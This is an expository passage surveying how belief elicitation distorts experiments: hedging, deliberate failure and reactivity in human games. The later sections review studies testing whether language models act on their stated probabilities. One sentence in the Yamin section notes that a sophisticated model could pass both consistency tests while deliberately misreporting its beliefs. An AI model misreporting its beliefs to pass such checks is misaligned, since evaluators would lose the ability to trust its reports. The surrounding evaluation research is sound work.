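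Even the line rules out the popular question of how likely a person's guess is to be within a certain distance of the right value. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber used this question to measure what they call cognitive uncertainty. The payoff difference between two neighbouring guesses changes steadily with the true value, but a guess is either within the distance or not, and no rescaling can make the two match. Enke and Graeber did not pay for these answers, so they gave subjects no incentive to distort their guesses. Pęski and Stewart suggest that an experimenter who wants to pay should ask about the expected loss compared with the best choice.

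### Test scores and ranks

Rewarding a subject for forecasting that her test score will reach a cutoff can be harmful, even though she has to do well to reach it. The best way to reach a cutoff is not always the best way to maximise the score. Pęski and Stewart give a deliberately unrealistic example in which a test repeats the same question four times, with the same four possible answers.

Suppose the subject's favourite answer has a 40% chance of being right, and she earns the fraction of items she gets right. If she gives that answer every time, she expects to earn 0.40 from the test and has a 40% chance of getting at least one item right. If she gives each possible answer once, she earns only 0.25 but is certain to get one right. If the experimenter also asks how likely she is to get at least one right, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism with a prize of 1, her expected total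 is 0.98 with the first strategy and 1.25 with the second. A real test could create a weaker version of this incentive if the same doubt affected several items.

The question about improvement is incentivizable, although it looks riskier because a subject can increase her improvement by failing the first half. Each item she fails on purpose lowers her expected marks in proportion to the improvement she gains. If she is equally likely to be paid for the test or the forecast, her best answers therefore stay the same as long as the prize for the forecast is no larger than the reward for a perfect test. For the cutoff question, reducing the prize makes distortion worthwhile for fewer beliefs but never eliminates it.

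Pęski and Stewart conclude that most experiments on confidence use payments that distort the task, and that most of the questions asked, including whether a participant is above the median or in a particular fifth of the group, are not incentivizable. Among the exceptions they mention, Katherine Coffman used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism to ask about each test item separately, which causes no distortion. Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen noticed the problem with the quadratic rule and tried to limit it by paying relatively little for beliefs.

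Another of their examples is the competition experiment that Danz and colleagues later repeated. Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, had 80 people in groups of four add up two-digit numbers. The first task paid 50 cents for each correct sum. The second was a tournament that paid the best performer in each group $2 per correct sum and the others nothing. Participants then chose between the two schemes in two further tasks, and a random draw decided which of the four tasks counted. At the end, they guessed their rank in the first two tasks and received $1 for each correct guess.

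Pęski and Stewart point out that somebody with little hope of winning could do badly on purpose and guess that she came last. In the tournament, this could have been profitable. A participant who solved ten problems had less than a 2% chance of winning $20, and the tournament counted only one time in four, so giving up would have cost her less than 10 cents on average. It would also have made her almost certain of the $1 for a correct guess. Only 27 of the 80 participants guessed their tournament rank correctly. In the first round, giving up would have cost her $1.25 on average, more than she could earn from a correct guess.

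However, the participants probably had no chance to plan this, because Niederle and Vesterlund described each task just before it began and asked for the guesses at the end. There is little sign that the payments distorted performance, although they could have. Only three people guessed that they had come last in the tournament, and participants solved more problems on average in that round than in the first.

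Surprise is less useful when the same subjects go through the procedure repeatedly, because they learn to expect the question. Pęski and Stewart also consider a design misleading if it depends on subjects wrongly believing that treating the task in isolation will earn them the most.

### Asking about the actions not taken

The restrictions on incentivizable questions apply when the experimenter asks for a single number. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that the experimenter can avoid them by asking for several. Under the paper's counterfactual scoring rule, the subject answers the same question about every action she could have taken, and the experimenter adds up the quadratic scores of her answers. In a quiz with four options, the subject would report how likely each option is to be right. She could not improve her score by choosing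 a wrong option, because the experimenter would compare the same four reports with the same answer key whichever option she chose. In theory, the rule works for any question in any task.

Chen and colleagues apply the rule to the choice between piece-rate pay and a tournament. The experimenter asks participants how likely they would be to earn at least a given amount under each scheme, and scores both answers. This requires knowing what each participant would have earned under the scheme they rejected. Chen and colleagues treat performance as the same under both schemes, but people may work harder in a tournament. The participants in the original experiment solved about 10 problems on average in the first round and 12 in the tournament, though practice may explain some of the increase.

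The number of questions can also become impractical. A test with four items and four options per item has 256 possible sets of answers. Chen and colleagues show that the experimenter can sometimes ask much less by splitting the question into parts that do not depend on the action. For example, suppose she wants to know the squared error that a subject expects from her guess a. Since

(a − θ)² = a² − 2aθ + θ²,

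she needs only the subject's expectations of θ and θ². If these are 0.4 and 0.25 and the guess is 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.10. Paying for an honest forecast of the error directly through the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism would reward larger errors, because the subject's winnings rise with the number she expects.

### Whether people exploit the incentive

These results all assume that subjects maximise their expected payment. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people also like to bet on their own ability. They tested the matching-probabilities method, in which a subject wins a prize through either her own performance or a random draw, as in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The higher her report, the more likely it is that her own performance will decide the prize. Subjects' reports about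 themselves were 18% higher than their true beliefs, so a true belief of 50% would become a report of 59%. Benoît and colleagues attribute at least 68% of what would normally be counted as overconfidence to motives other than money. They also found that people dislike betting on doing badly, which could discourage them from failing on purpose.

None of these papers measures how often people fail on purpose to earn more for a forecast. The closest evidence comes from a study by Healy and John Kagel, who looked for deliberate misreporting. Pairs of subjects had to agree on a probability or another estimate in a chat window, and two coders read the chats. At most three of roughly 150 pairs discussed reporting something other than what they believed. Healy and Kagel then tried a payment rule that rewards exaggeration. Only one of more than 30 subjects mentioned this incentive, and their partner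 dismissed it.

Those pairs answered questions about things they could not influence, such as coloured marbles and the capital of Australia. The study suggests that few people look for ways to profit from a false report, but a subject who fails on purpose can still report her belief honestly. An experimenter could test for deliberate failure by adding an obviously wrong option to each quiz question and announcing the forecast payments in advance. If more subjects chose that option under a heavily weighted quadratic rule than under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, the difference would measure how many were failing for the money.

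## Experiments that separate predictors from actors

A better payment rule can remove a player's reasons to misreport her belief or to fail on purpose, but no payment rule removes reactivity, because she still has to think about the question. To be sure of avoiding reactivity, an experimenter has to ask someone other than the player for the prediction.

Some experimenters have someone other than the player make the prediction. Others still ask the player, but they either ask her about the whole group instead of her own opponent or score her answer against a different player's move. Both methods weaken the hedge but do not address reactivity.

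### When the question changes the play

To measure reactivity, experimenters compare players who are asked to state their beliefs with players who are not. In *Thinking Like a Game Theorist*, Croson (2000) asked players which option their opponent would probably choose and paid nothing for the answer. In her prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 75 if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 85 and the cooperator 25. A player therefore earned 10 more by defecting if the opponent cooperated and 5 more if the opponent defected, so anyone who cared only about their own earnings could choose without predicting the opponent's move. Blanco and colleagues report that players who had to state a belief were nevertheless more likely to defect. Perhaps the question led them to go through the payoffs case by case.

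In *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, Erev, Bornstein and Wallsten (1993) used a public goods game, in which each player can give up something of her own to benefit the group. Players who first stated probabilities responded less to differences in payoffs. Erev and Wallsten (1993) followed this up in *The effect of explicit probabilities on decision weights* with an experiment in which subjects chose among gambles.

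Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, compared paid belief elicitation, unpaid belief elicitation and no elicitation in a game with several rounds. Payment made the stated beliefs significantly more accurate and tended to raise contributions above those in both other conditions.

Hedging does not obviously explain those higher contributions. In a typical public goods game, four players might each have 20 tokens, with every token in the common pot paying 0.4 to each player. Contributing a token then costs the contributor 0.6 whatever the others do. Her contribution does not add to her risk, so payment for accuracy gives her no financial reason to contribute more. The payment could still matter to someone who contributes only because she expects others to, and who would feel cheated if they didn't.

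### A game with one very large prize

In *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, Rutström and Wilcox (2008) chose a game in which they expected reactivity to be easy to detect. In each round, two players chose at the same time and earned the following amounts.

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | Row $3.80, column $0 | Row $0, column $0.20 |
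| Row player chooses down | Row $0, column $0.20 | Row $0.20, column $0 |

The $3.80 prize draws the row player towards up, but a column player who expects up will choose right. Each pair played together for 36 rounds. One group played without being asked to predict their opponent's choices. In a second group, players guessed before each round which option their opponent would choose, for no pay. In the third, they stated a probability in steps of ten percentage points and earned up to 10 cents a round under the quadratic rule.

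In the first 12 rounds, row players who were paid for stating probabilities chose up at a different rate from those who were not asked a question (p = 0.04 on one test and 0.055 on another). There was no clear difference in the last 12 rounds or over the whole game. The paid question had no detectable effect on column players, and the unpaid guess had no detectable effect on either player.

Rutström and Wilcox then fitted a learning model to the row players' choices. In the model, a player starts with a belief about her opponent and revises it as she sees his moves. The table gives the starting beliefs that best fit the choices.

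| | No question | Unpaid guess | Paid probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 40 | 46 | 46 |
| Row players' estimated starting belief that column would choose left | 89% | 62% | 45% |
| Column players who chose left in the first round | 40% | 22% | 35% |
| Weight of the starting belief, in rounds of experience | 0.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

Row players who were not asked for their beliefs behaved as if they were very optimistic about the large prize, although the estimate of 89% is imprecise (standard error 29 points). Those who were paid for their stated probabilities began closer to the truth and held their starting beliefs more firmly. Their choices also responded about 70% more strongly to expected payoffs calculated from the model. The group that was not asked needed perhaps 20 rounds to develop equally accurate beliefs. In the published version, Rutström and Wilcox (2009) suggest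 that stating beliefs may substitute for experience.

Hedging probably did not cause the change, because at most 10 cents a round was at stake on the report. But unlike the unpaid question, the paid one came with money, longer instructions, a finer scale and a table of payments to study, and the experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

### Why the studies disagree

Several experiments found no significant reactivity. Rutström and Wilcox list three of them, including Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker's study of 14 games and Nyarko and Schotter's study, and offer two explanations for why results on reactivity differ.

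Some experiments had little chance of detecting an effect. Rutström and Wilcox simulated two groups of 40 pairs. Players in one group learned by forming beliefs about their opponents, and players in the other repeated whatever had paid off before. They then used a standard test to check whether row players' behaviour changed differently over the game in the two groups. The test detected a difference in 98% of simulations when the large prize was 19 times the small one, as in their experiment, but in only 26% when it was twice as large. With equal prizes the figure was 4%, about what chance alone would produce. Finding no effect in a more balanced game is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

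Their other explanation is psychological. A large prize may attract a player before she has thought about her opponent, and having to state a belief makes her think. If she would choose the same option on impulse and on reflection, stating a belief doesn't change her choice. In their experiment, only the row players faced a conflict between impulse and reflection. They see a similar conflict in Croson's prisoner's dilemma, between the appeal of a good and equal outcome and the temptation to defect, but none in the game that Nyarko and Schotter used.

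Both explanations predict stronger effects in lopsided games, so the row players' results cannot distinguish between them. The experiment detected no change in the column players' early play, although the simulations put its chance of detecting one at 99%. This favours the psychological explanation, but column players could earn no more than 20 cents a round from the game and may have cared less. Rutström and Wilcox also developed the psychological explanation after seeing the results, and their idea of a conflict is loose enough to fit many games in hindsight.

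An experimenter therefore can't reliably predict from the payoffs whether asking about beliefs will change behaviour. The direct check is to include a group that plays without being asked. In a single-round game, asking after the decision also keeps the question from affecting it, but the player may then adjust her stated belief to justify what she did. Blanco and colleagues mention a study of that possibility by Siegfried Berninghaus and co-authors. In a game with many rounds, asking afterwards protects only the first decision, since every later decision still follows a question. *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of belief elicitation by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), includes order effects and hedging among the practical issues.

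### Asking about everyone else

The mildest separation is to ask a player about all the others in the session, as Blanco and colleagues did with groups of nine in the London prisoner's dilemma.

How much this weakens the hedge depends on how similar she expects the others to be. Let ρ be the correlation between any two players' choices as she sees it. It is 0 if learning one person's choice would tell her nothing about another's, and 1 if she is certain that they will all do the same. The correlation between her partner's choice and the share of n players who make that choice, counting her partner among them, is

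√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With nine players, the correlation between the partner's choice and the group result is one third when ρ = 0 and 0.75 when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 1, the group result is as good for hedging as the partner's own choice. Adding players makes hedging harder, but only to a limit, because the correlation never falls below √ρ.

If the experimenter matches players anonymously and at random, asking the first mover about the group instead of her partner loses little information. She knows nothing that sets her partner apart, so if she expects six of nine people to cooperate, she should put his chance of cooperating at two in three. The two questions are no longer equivalent once she knows something about him. In the 36-round game, a row player learned about one particular opponent, so her forecast for the whole session would have been a poor measure of what she expected from him.

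### Scoring the belief against a different player

Experimenters can also have a subject act with one partner but score her prediction against someone else's play. Armantier and Treich did this in an earlier study (2009) of why people bid too much in two-bidder auctions. Each subject bid against one partner, and the experimenters used a different partner's play to score her prediction of her chance of winning. Losing to the first partner therefore did not by itself make a pessimistic prediction correct.

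Blanco and colleagues point out that this reduces hedging but does not always eliminate it. The subject may be unsure how people in general behave, and that uncertainty applies to both partners. In their example, an extreme version of the coordination game, she thinks that either everyone will choose A or everyone will choose B. She can then choose A with one player and guess that the other will choose B. If she is right, exactly one of the two bets will win, as it would if both concerned the same person.

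Suppose each bet pays £10, she has square-root utility and she thinks each player has a 65% chance of choosing A. If she thinks all the players will make the same choice, she has the same options as in the original game, and she again hedges to secure £10.

Now suppose instead that she thinks the two players choose independently. Choosing A and guessing B no longer guarantees anything:

| | Wins £20 | Wins £10 | Wins nothing | Average |
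|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A, guess A | 42% | 46% | 12% | £13 |
| Choose A, guess B | 23% | 55% | 23% | £10 |

The attempted hedge pays less on average and is almost twice as likely to leave her with nothing, so no sensible player would choose it.

Most real beliefs lie between these extremes. Let p be her probability that a given player chooses A, and let s be her probability that the first player chooses A and the second B. Then

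s = (1 − ρ)p(1 − p).

If she chooses A and guesses A, she wins both bets with probability p − s and exactly one with probability 2s. If she chooses A and guesses B, she wins both with probability s and exactly one with probability 1 − 2s. With square-root utility and the single prize as the unit of money, she hedges when

√2·s + (1 − 2s) > √2(p − s) + 2s,

which rearranges to

s < (1 − √2·p)/(4 − 2√2).

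The next table converts this into the smallest correlation that makes hedging worthwhile.

| Chance that a given player chooses A | Hedges if ρ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.96 |

At p = 0.65, a correlation of 0.70 is a strong assumption, because learning that one player had chosen A would raise her estimate for the other from 65% to about 89%. She might think this way if she believed that everyone else knew a convention she didn't. Much weaker correlations are enough when p is near 50%, and players who know nothing about each other often hold beliefs in that range.

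Asking subjects to predict a player other than their partner weakens the link between their prediction and their action more than asking about the group does. The correlation between the two bets is then ρ, the correlation between any two players' choices. With ρ = 0.2, it is 0.2 for a different player and 0.54 for the share of nine players, including the partner, who choose a given action. Paying for either the prediction or the action at random removes the hedge in theory, even when ρ = 1.

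In 2010, Armantier and Treich called using two partners promising but said its effectiveness in practice was mostly unproven. A direct test would have one group play both tasks with the same partner and another group play each task with a different partner, in a game where hedging is as easy to see as it was in Copenhagen. Asking subjects how alike they expect other players to be would also show whether those who still hedged with two partners were the ones who expected everyone to choose alike.

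### Predictors who do not play

The strongest way to separate prediction from action is to have the predictions made by observers who don't play the game. They have no payoff from the game to hedge, no choice of their own to justify, and no way to make the event easier to predict. If the players answer no questions and never learn the forecasts, the forecasts cannot change how they play.

According to Blanco and colleagues, Haruvy, Lahav and Noussair (2007) used observers in an experimental asset market. The observers did not trade, but both they and the traders predicted the asset's value and earned money for accuracy. The two groups' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

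Equal accuracy suggests that any distortion is small, but it does not rule out hedging. Suppose an event has an 80% chance. A trader who knows this might report 70% as insurance, while an observer who knows less might believe and report 70%. Both would earn the same score, so the trader's experience of the market could hide the effect of her hedging.

The direction of the errors would be more revealing. A risk-averse trader who holds a lot of the asset gains if its price rises, so hedging should lower her forecast. Hedging should raise the forecast of a trader who has sold her holdings and hopes to buy back cheaply. If holders forecast lower prices than sellers, and observers fell in between, hedging would be a likely cause. But people who expect a price rise also tend to buy, which pushes the difference in the opposite direction. An experimenter could separate the two effects by assigning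 the holdings at random.

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On Eliciting Beliefs in Strategic Games*, found that observers predicted play differently than the players did. Armantier and Treich suggest that the players' stakes and opportunities to hedge may explain this. Rutström and Wilcox cite the same study as evidence that players' stated beliefs may not be independent of their choices. Such dependence could arise without hedging. A player may form a belief by asking herself what she would do in her opponent's place, or may choose an action first and then find a belief to support it.

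Players differ from observers in having both a stake and a decision to make, so comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations. An experimenter could separate them by adding a group of observers who each earn the same as a particular player but choose nothing. If this group's predictions resembled the players', the stake would be responsible, whereas if they resembled the other observers', making the decision would be. Armantier and Treich's dice experiment had already shown, using fixed bonuses, that a stake alone can shift predictions.

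Observers can also misjudge what others will do. Huck and Weizsäcker (2002), in *Do Players Correctly Estimate What Others Do?*, found that people's beliefs about others were conservative, meaning too close to an even split. A paid observer may also shade her report in that direction, so removing her stake in the outcome does not guarantee that her report matches the truth, or even her own belief.

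Armantier and Treich see two further problems outside the laboratory. First, a person with no stake in an event may never have had a reason to learn about it. Karni's example of a stake is a surgeon who worries about her reputation when she gives an opinion on how an operation will turn out. A colleague with no connection to the case could speak more freely, but would probably know less about the patient. Second, a predictor without a stake can acquire one. If she can bet on the event after making her forecast, the design is again prone to hedging, and anyone who plans such a bet has a reason to distort the forecast.

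### What an observer's belief cannot explain

Even a well-informed and honest observer reports only her own belief. This is a serious loss if the experimenter wanted the actor's belief to explain what the actor did. In Manski's ultimatum game example, an observer can estimate the chance that a low offer would be rejected, but that estimate cannot show whether a particular proposer was generous out of fairness or fear of rejection.

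Using observers can also make sensible behaviour look irrational. Suppose half of all people, actors and observers alike, think a partner has an 80% chance of cooperating, the other half think 20%, and cooperating is best for anyone who puts the chance above 50%. Every actor follows her own belief, so half of them cooperate. If the experimenter pairs each actor with an observer at random, the actor's choice will fit the observer's belief only half the time, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that people ignore their beliefs.

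The average of the observers' answers is 50%, which is correct for the group but does not help explain why some actors cooperated and others did not. An experimenter can still use the average to judge whether an action was reasonable given what an outsider could have known, and it may be enough for one who mainly wants a good forecast of play. Human observers are always different people from the actor, but an evaluator can put the question to the same AI model in a fresh context.

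How much the experimenter loses also depends on how well actors can report the beliefs that guide them. Rutström and Wilcox argue that a player may feel drawn to an option without being aware of any belief behind it, so when asked for her belief, she has to infer it much as an outsider would. Blanco and colleagues cite a brain-imaging experiment by Meghana Bhatt and Colin Camerer that fits this view. It found that choosing an action and forming a belief about the same game involved substantially different processes. The active brain areas overlapped in the 23% of trials where the player's belief was accurate and her action was the best response to it.

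Rutström and Wilcox used the 36-round game to compare the beliefs players stated with those an outsider could infer. They estimated each row player's belief from her opponent's earlier moves, giving recent moves more weight. In the simplest version, which has no starting belief, each move has γ times the weight of the next one. If γ = 0.9 and the opponent chose left and then right twice, left has a weight of 0.81 out of a total of 2.71, so the inferred belief that he will choose left next is 30%. If he instead chose right twice and then left, it is 37%.

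Among players who were paid for stating probabilities, the average correlation between a player's choices and her stated beliefs was 0.21. The correlation with inferred beliefs was 0.27, or 0.29 when the inference also accounted for how the opponent had reacted to particular results. Only the 0.29 correlation was significantly higher than the one for stated beliefs, and not on every test. In Nyarko and Schotter's game, by contrast, stated beliefs explained choices better than inferred ones.

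Inferring beliefs this way avoids hedging and reactivity, since nobody has to answer a question. But it needs a record of earlier play and an assumption about how people learn from it. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred beliefs will be wrong too.

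## Studies comparing what language models say with what they do

An evaluator can ask a language model for its belief in one conversation and for its action in a new conversation that contains nothing from the first. The belief question then cannot change the model's action, as it might with a human player, who still has her stated belief in mind when she acts. Yamin and colleagues separated the two questions for this reason, citing Croson's experiment and the hedging study by Blanco and colleagues as evidence that asking people for their beliefs can contaminate their actions.

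### Testing whether a stated belief fits the action

A model's stated probability might be unrelated to its decisions. Yamin and colleagues test for a connection without assuming they know the model's goal. They assume only that it tends to choose actions it values more, perhaps with some randomness, and that each action's value depends on the outcome.

Their first test is whether the action contains information that the stated belief leaves out. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 60% of those 50 have it, compared with 20% of the others, the model used information about the patients in its diagnoses that it left out of its stated beliefs. If the stated beliefs summarised everything relevant, the disease would be equally common in both groups, though not necessarily at a rate of 40%, because a sincere belief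 can be wrong.

The second test is whether actions shift steadily with beliefs. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model should move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. If there are only two actions, it should diagnose the disease more often. A third option, such as declining to diagnose, can become more common and then less common as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore check whether the actions can be assigned values that make the overall shift go in one direction.

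A model that chose its numbers and its actions at random would pass the first test, so passing that test alone means little. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passing both tests behaves exactly like some roughly rational decision-maker who holds the stated belief. They add that a sophisticated model could pass both while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The tests would detect some kinds of hedging but not others. In the earlier betting example, the subject with logarithmic utility reported 0.50 for every belief from 0.50 to 0.70. She would fail the first test, because the size of her bet still reveals which of those beliefs she holds. A subject who only shades her reports would pass both tests, because her reports still differ whenever her beliefs differ and keep the same order.

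Yamin and colleagues tested models on four medical tasks. Two used real patient records, one for structural heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two used probability models of fever and crying in children, built by an expert in pediatric medicine. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions. To elicit an action, they asked the model first whether it could make a diagnosis, then which diagnosis it would give if it had to choose. The answers gave three possible actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

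All 16 combinations of task and model setting failed the first test. Yamin and colleagues measured how much information the actions added by training a statistical model to predict the true condition, first from the stated belief alone and then from the belief and the action together.

| Model setting | Average cut in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks where it clearly passed the second test |
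|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

Adding the action clearly improved the predictions in 8 of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is fair on average, but not for heart disease, where adding the action cut the error by 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22% for DeepSeek R1. Correcting the reports for consistent over- or understatement did not make any combination pass.

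Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the second test. For six others, the results were compatible with actions that sometimes stayed level as the stated probability rose. In the remaining combination, Llama on the fever task, actions moved in the wrong direction at some point.

The standard prompts did not mention a score. In one variant, Yamin and colleagues told the model that its probability would be scored by squared error, as in the quadratic rule. For both GPT-5 settings and DeepSeek R1, this changed the reports about as much as repeating the standard prompt did. Llama's reports changed much more. The variant altered only the belief question, so it shows the effect of mentioning a scoring rule but gave the models no reason to hedge.

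### What a fresh context leaves out

An honest model can fail the first test because the two conversations are separate. If it arrives at 60% in one and 45% in the other, and then acts on the 45%, its action will contain information that the stated 60% does not.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much a model's belief depends on the reasoning before it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 produce several lines of reasoning about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Stated probabilities and decisions also predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when both came after the same line of reasoning.

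Eliciting the belief in a fresh context therefore has a milder version of the problem with human observers. The evaluator gets an uncontaminated belief, but it may differ from the belief behind the action she wants to explain.

For their main study, Smolin and Wilder treated the belief as a hidden quantity that every answer measures imperfectly. They put 16 separate questions to each model about each of 500 cases in three areas:

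- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result

Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the event was, and only one of those asked for a number. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of these came in matched sets that framed the same choice differently. For example, a risk-neutral decision-maker would choose the same way if told to act when the chance is above 20%, if offered a bet that gains four points or loses one, or if told that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm.

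Smolin and Wilder then inferred one number per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

Some weaker models also needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under another framing. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. If it reflects risk aversion, the strongest models may have less reason to hedge, though bets of a few points are a weak test of how a model would treat larger stakes.

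The bets and error costs gave the model payoffs for its decisions, but it earned nothing for reporting an accurate probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore measured how consistent the model's beliefs and actions were when it had no financial reason to misstate either.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found much less agreement between models' beliefs and their bets. The researchers asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. They told each model to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money, and stressed that it should bet in line with its beliefs.

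If a model thinks an event has a 70% chance and the market price implies 40%, it should bet on the event. No model bet in line with its stated beliefs more than 79% of the time, and many strong models, including the GPT models, bet against theirs in most cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were further from the optimal bet than a bet of zero would have been.

Difficulty with the arithmetic of betting probably does not explain this, since GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models bet perfectly on a fair coin when the market price was wrong. The models might have revised their probabilities after seeing the market price, which is evidence about the event, but moving part of the way towards the price would not reverse a bet. A model that lowered its probability from 70% to 50% after seeing a price of 40% should still bet on the event, but should bet less.

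Each model bet consistently across the two goals, with a correlation of around 90% between the sides it chose under each. Pal and colleagues suggest that their methods of eliciting beliefs may not capture whatever guides the bets, or that the models have no single fixed belief.

The main text does not specify whether the belief question and the bet shared a conversation. The model had a stated goal for the bet, but no reward depended on the accuracy of its belief. In a second test, which used separate conversations, models answered trivia questions and could call a search tool that they knew to be reliable. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for two combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero.

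The models in this study are older than most of those that Smolin and Wilder tested, and consistency may have improved since. Pal and colleagues also found that a model's consistency correlated moderately with its accuracy on a task (0.51 on average) and much less with its calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities matched actual frequencies (0.17 on average). An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model with accurate probabilities also acts on them.

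Researchers can also estimate a model's belief without asking the model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights, move through a small grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers to decode the model's beliefs about its position and progress from its internal activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best move given the decoded belief.

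Across 3,194 moves, the average gap between the model's actions and its decoded beliefs was 0.47 when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The gap narrowed even though the decoded beliefs became less certain after reasoning.

These estimates are rough, so some of the measured gap may come from errors in them. After the model had reasoned, the inferred values predicted its move only 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves, and the classifiers identified its exact location in only 13% of cases from parts of the grid task they had not seen in training.

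In separate passes, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model directly about its surroundings, but they did not use its answers to calculate the gap. Where they describe these questions, they mention no score. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it had correctly reported that the way was blocked.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, an earlier benchmark, compares models' stated opinions and values with the actions they choose. It is less relevant to hedging because outcomes can prove a forecast right or wrong, but not an opinion.

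### Asking for confidence and a decision together

Other evaluations ask for both in the same context, which is closer to a hedging-prone design. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to answer difficult questions or abstain, and to state their confidence in the same response. The prompt promised 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. A model with confidence c should answer only if

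c − (1 − c)λ ≥ 0, or c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is about 91%. A model that is 70% sure would lose 2.3 points on average by answering.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, and neither the models' stated confidence nor their rate of abstaining changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more. It still answered so often that only 26% of its decisions were optimal given its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

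Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a stake distorts a model's stated belief. The higher the penalty, the more the model stands to gain from being right. A risk-averse model that also expected credit for accurate confidence should therefore have stated lower confidence as the penalty rose. Stated confidence stayed steady instead, which Wang and colleagues see as a good sign. But the penalty did not affect the models' decisions either, so they may have ignored it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that does respond to stakes.

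Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did find models that responded. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to solve coding tasks. An accepted contract earned the model $1 for success and cost it $1 for failure. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined, with all earlier contracts and results in its context.

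Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. All the models forecast success more than half the time, even after repeated failures, but their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts. Some became much more cautious. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, learned to accept about half of the contracts, although its forecasts fell much less. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion.

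These models had a stake in the event, and their decisions suggested some risk aversion, but they had no reason to hedge because they earned nothing for their forecasts. If Barkan and colleagues had also rewarded accurate forecasts, a risk-averse model that accepted a contract could have hedged against failure by forecasting a lower chance of success than it believed.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether models act on their stated confidence, even though both elicited it in the same context as the decision. Wang and colleagues think models have a strong tendency to answer whatever the penalty. Models may not have an equally strong tendency to accept contracts, which could explain the difference.

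Close agreement between confidence and action does not show that the confidence guided the action. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested four models that answered a question and stated their confidence, then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted whether they would give the answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

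In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents studied financial data, decided whether returns were predictable and submitted a forecasting model. Each agent also stated the probability that its model would beat a simple benchmark, the historical average. In all 3,990 runs of the main experiments with commercial agents, the agent concluded that returns were predictable exactly when it stated a probability of at least 50%.

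The table covers the runs with a positive conclusion in one set of simulated data.

| Agent | Average stated chance of beating the benchmark | How often its model did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

Once the researchers knew the agent's yes-or-no conclusion, its stated probability barely helped them predict whether the model would succeed, lowering the Brier score by at most 0.005. The probability seems to have done little more than restate the conclusion as a number. An evaluator who asks for both together could mistake their agreement for evidence that the agent acts on its beliefs.

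### Forecasts of the model's own work

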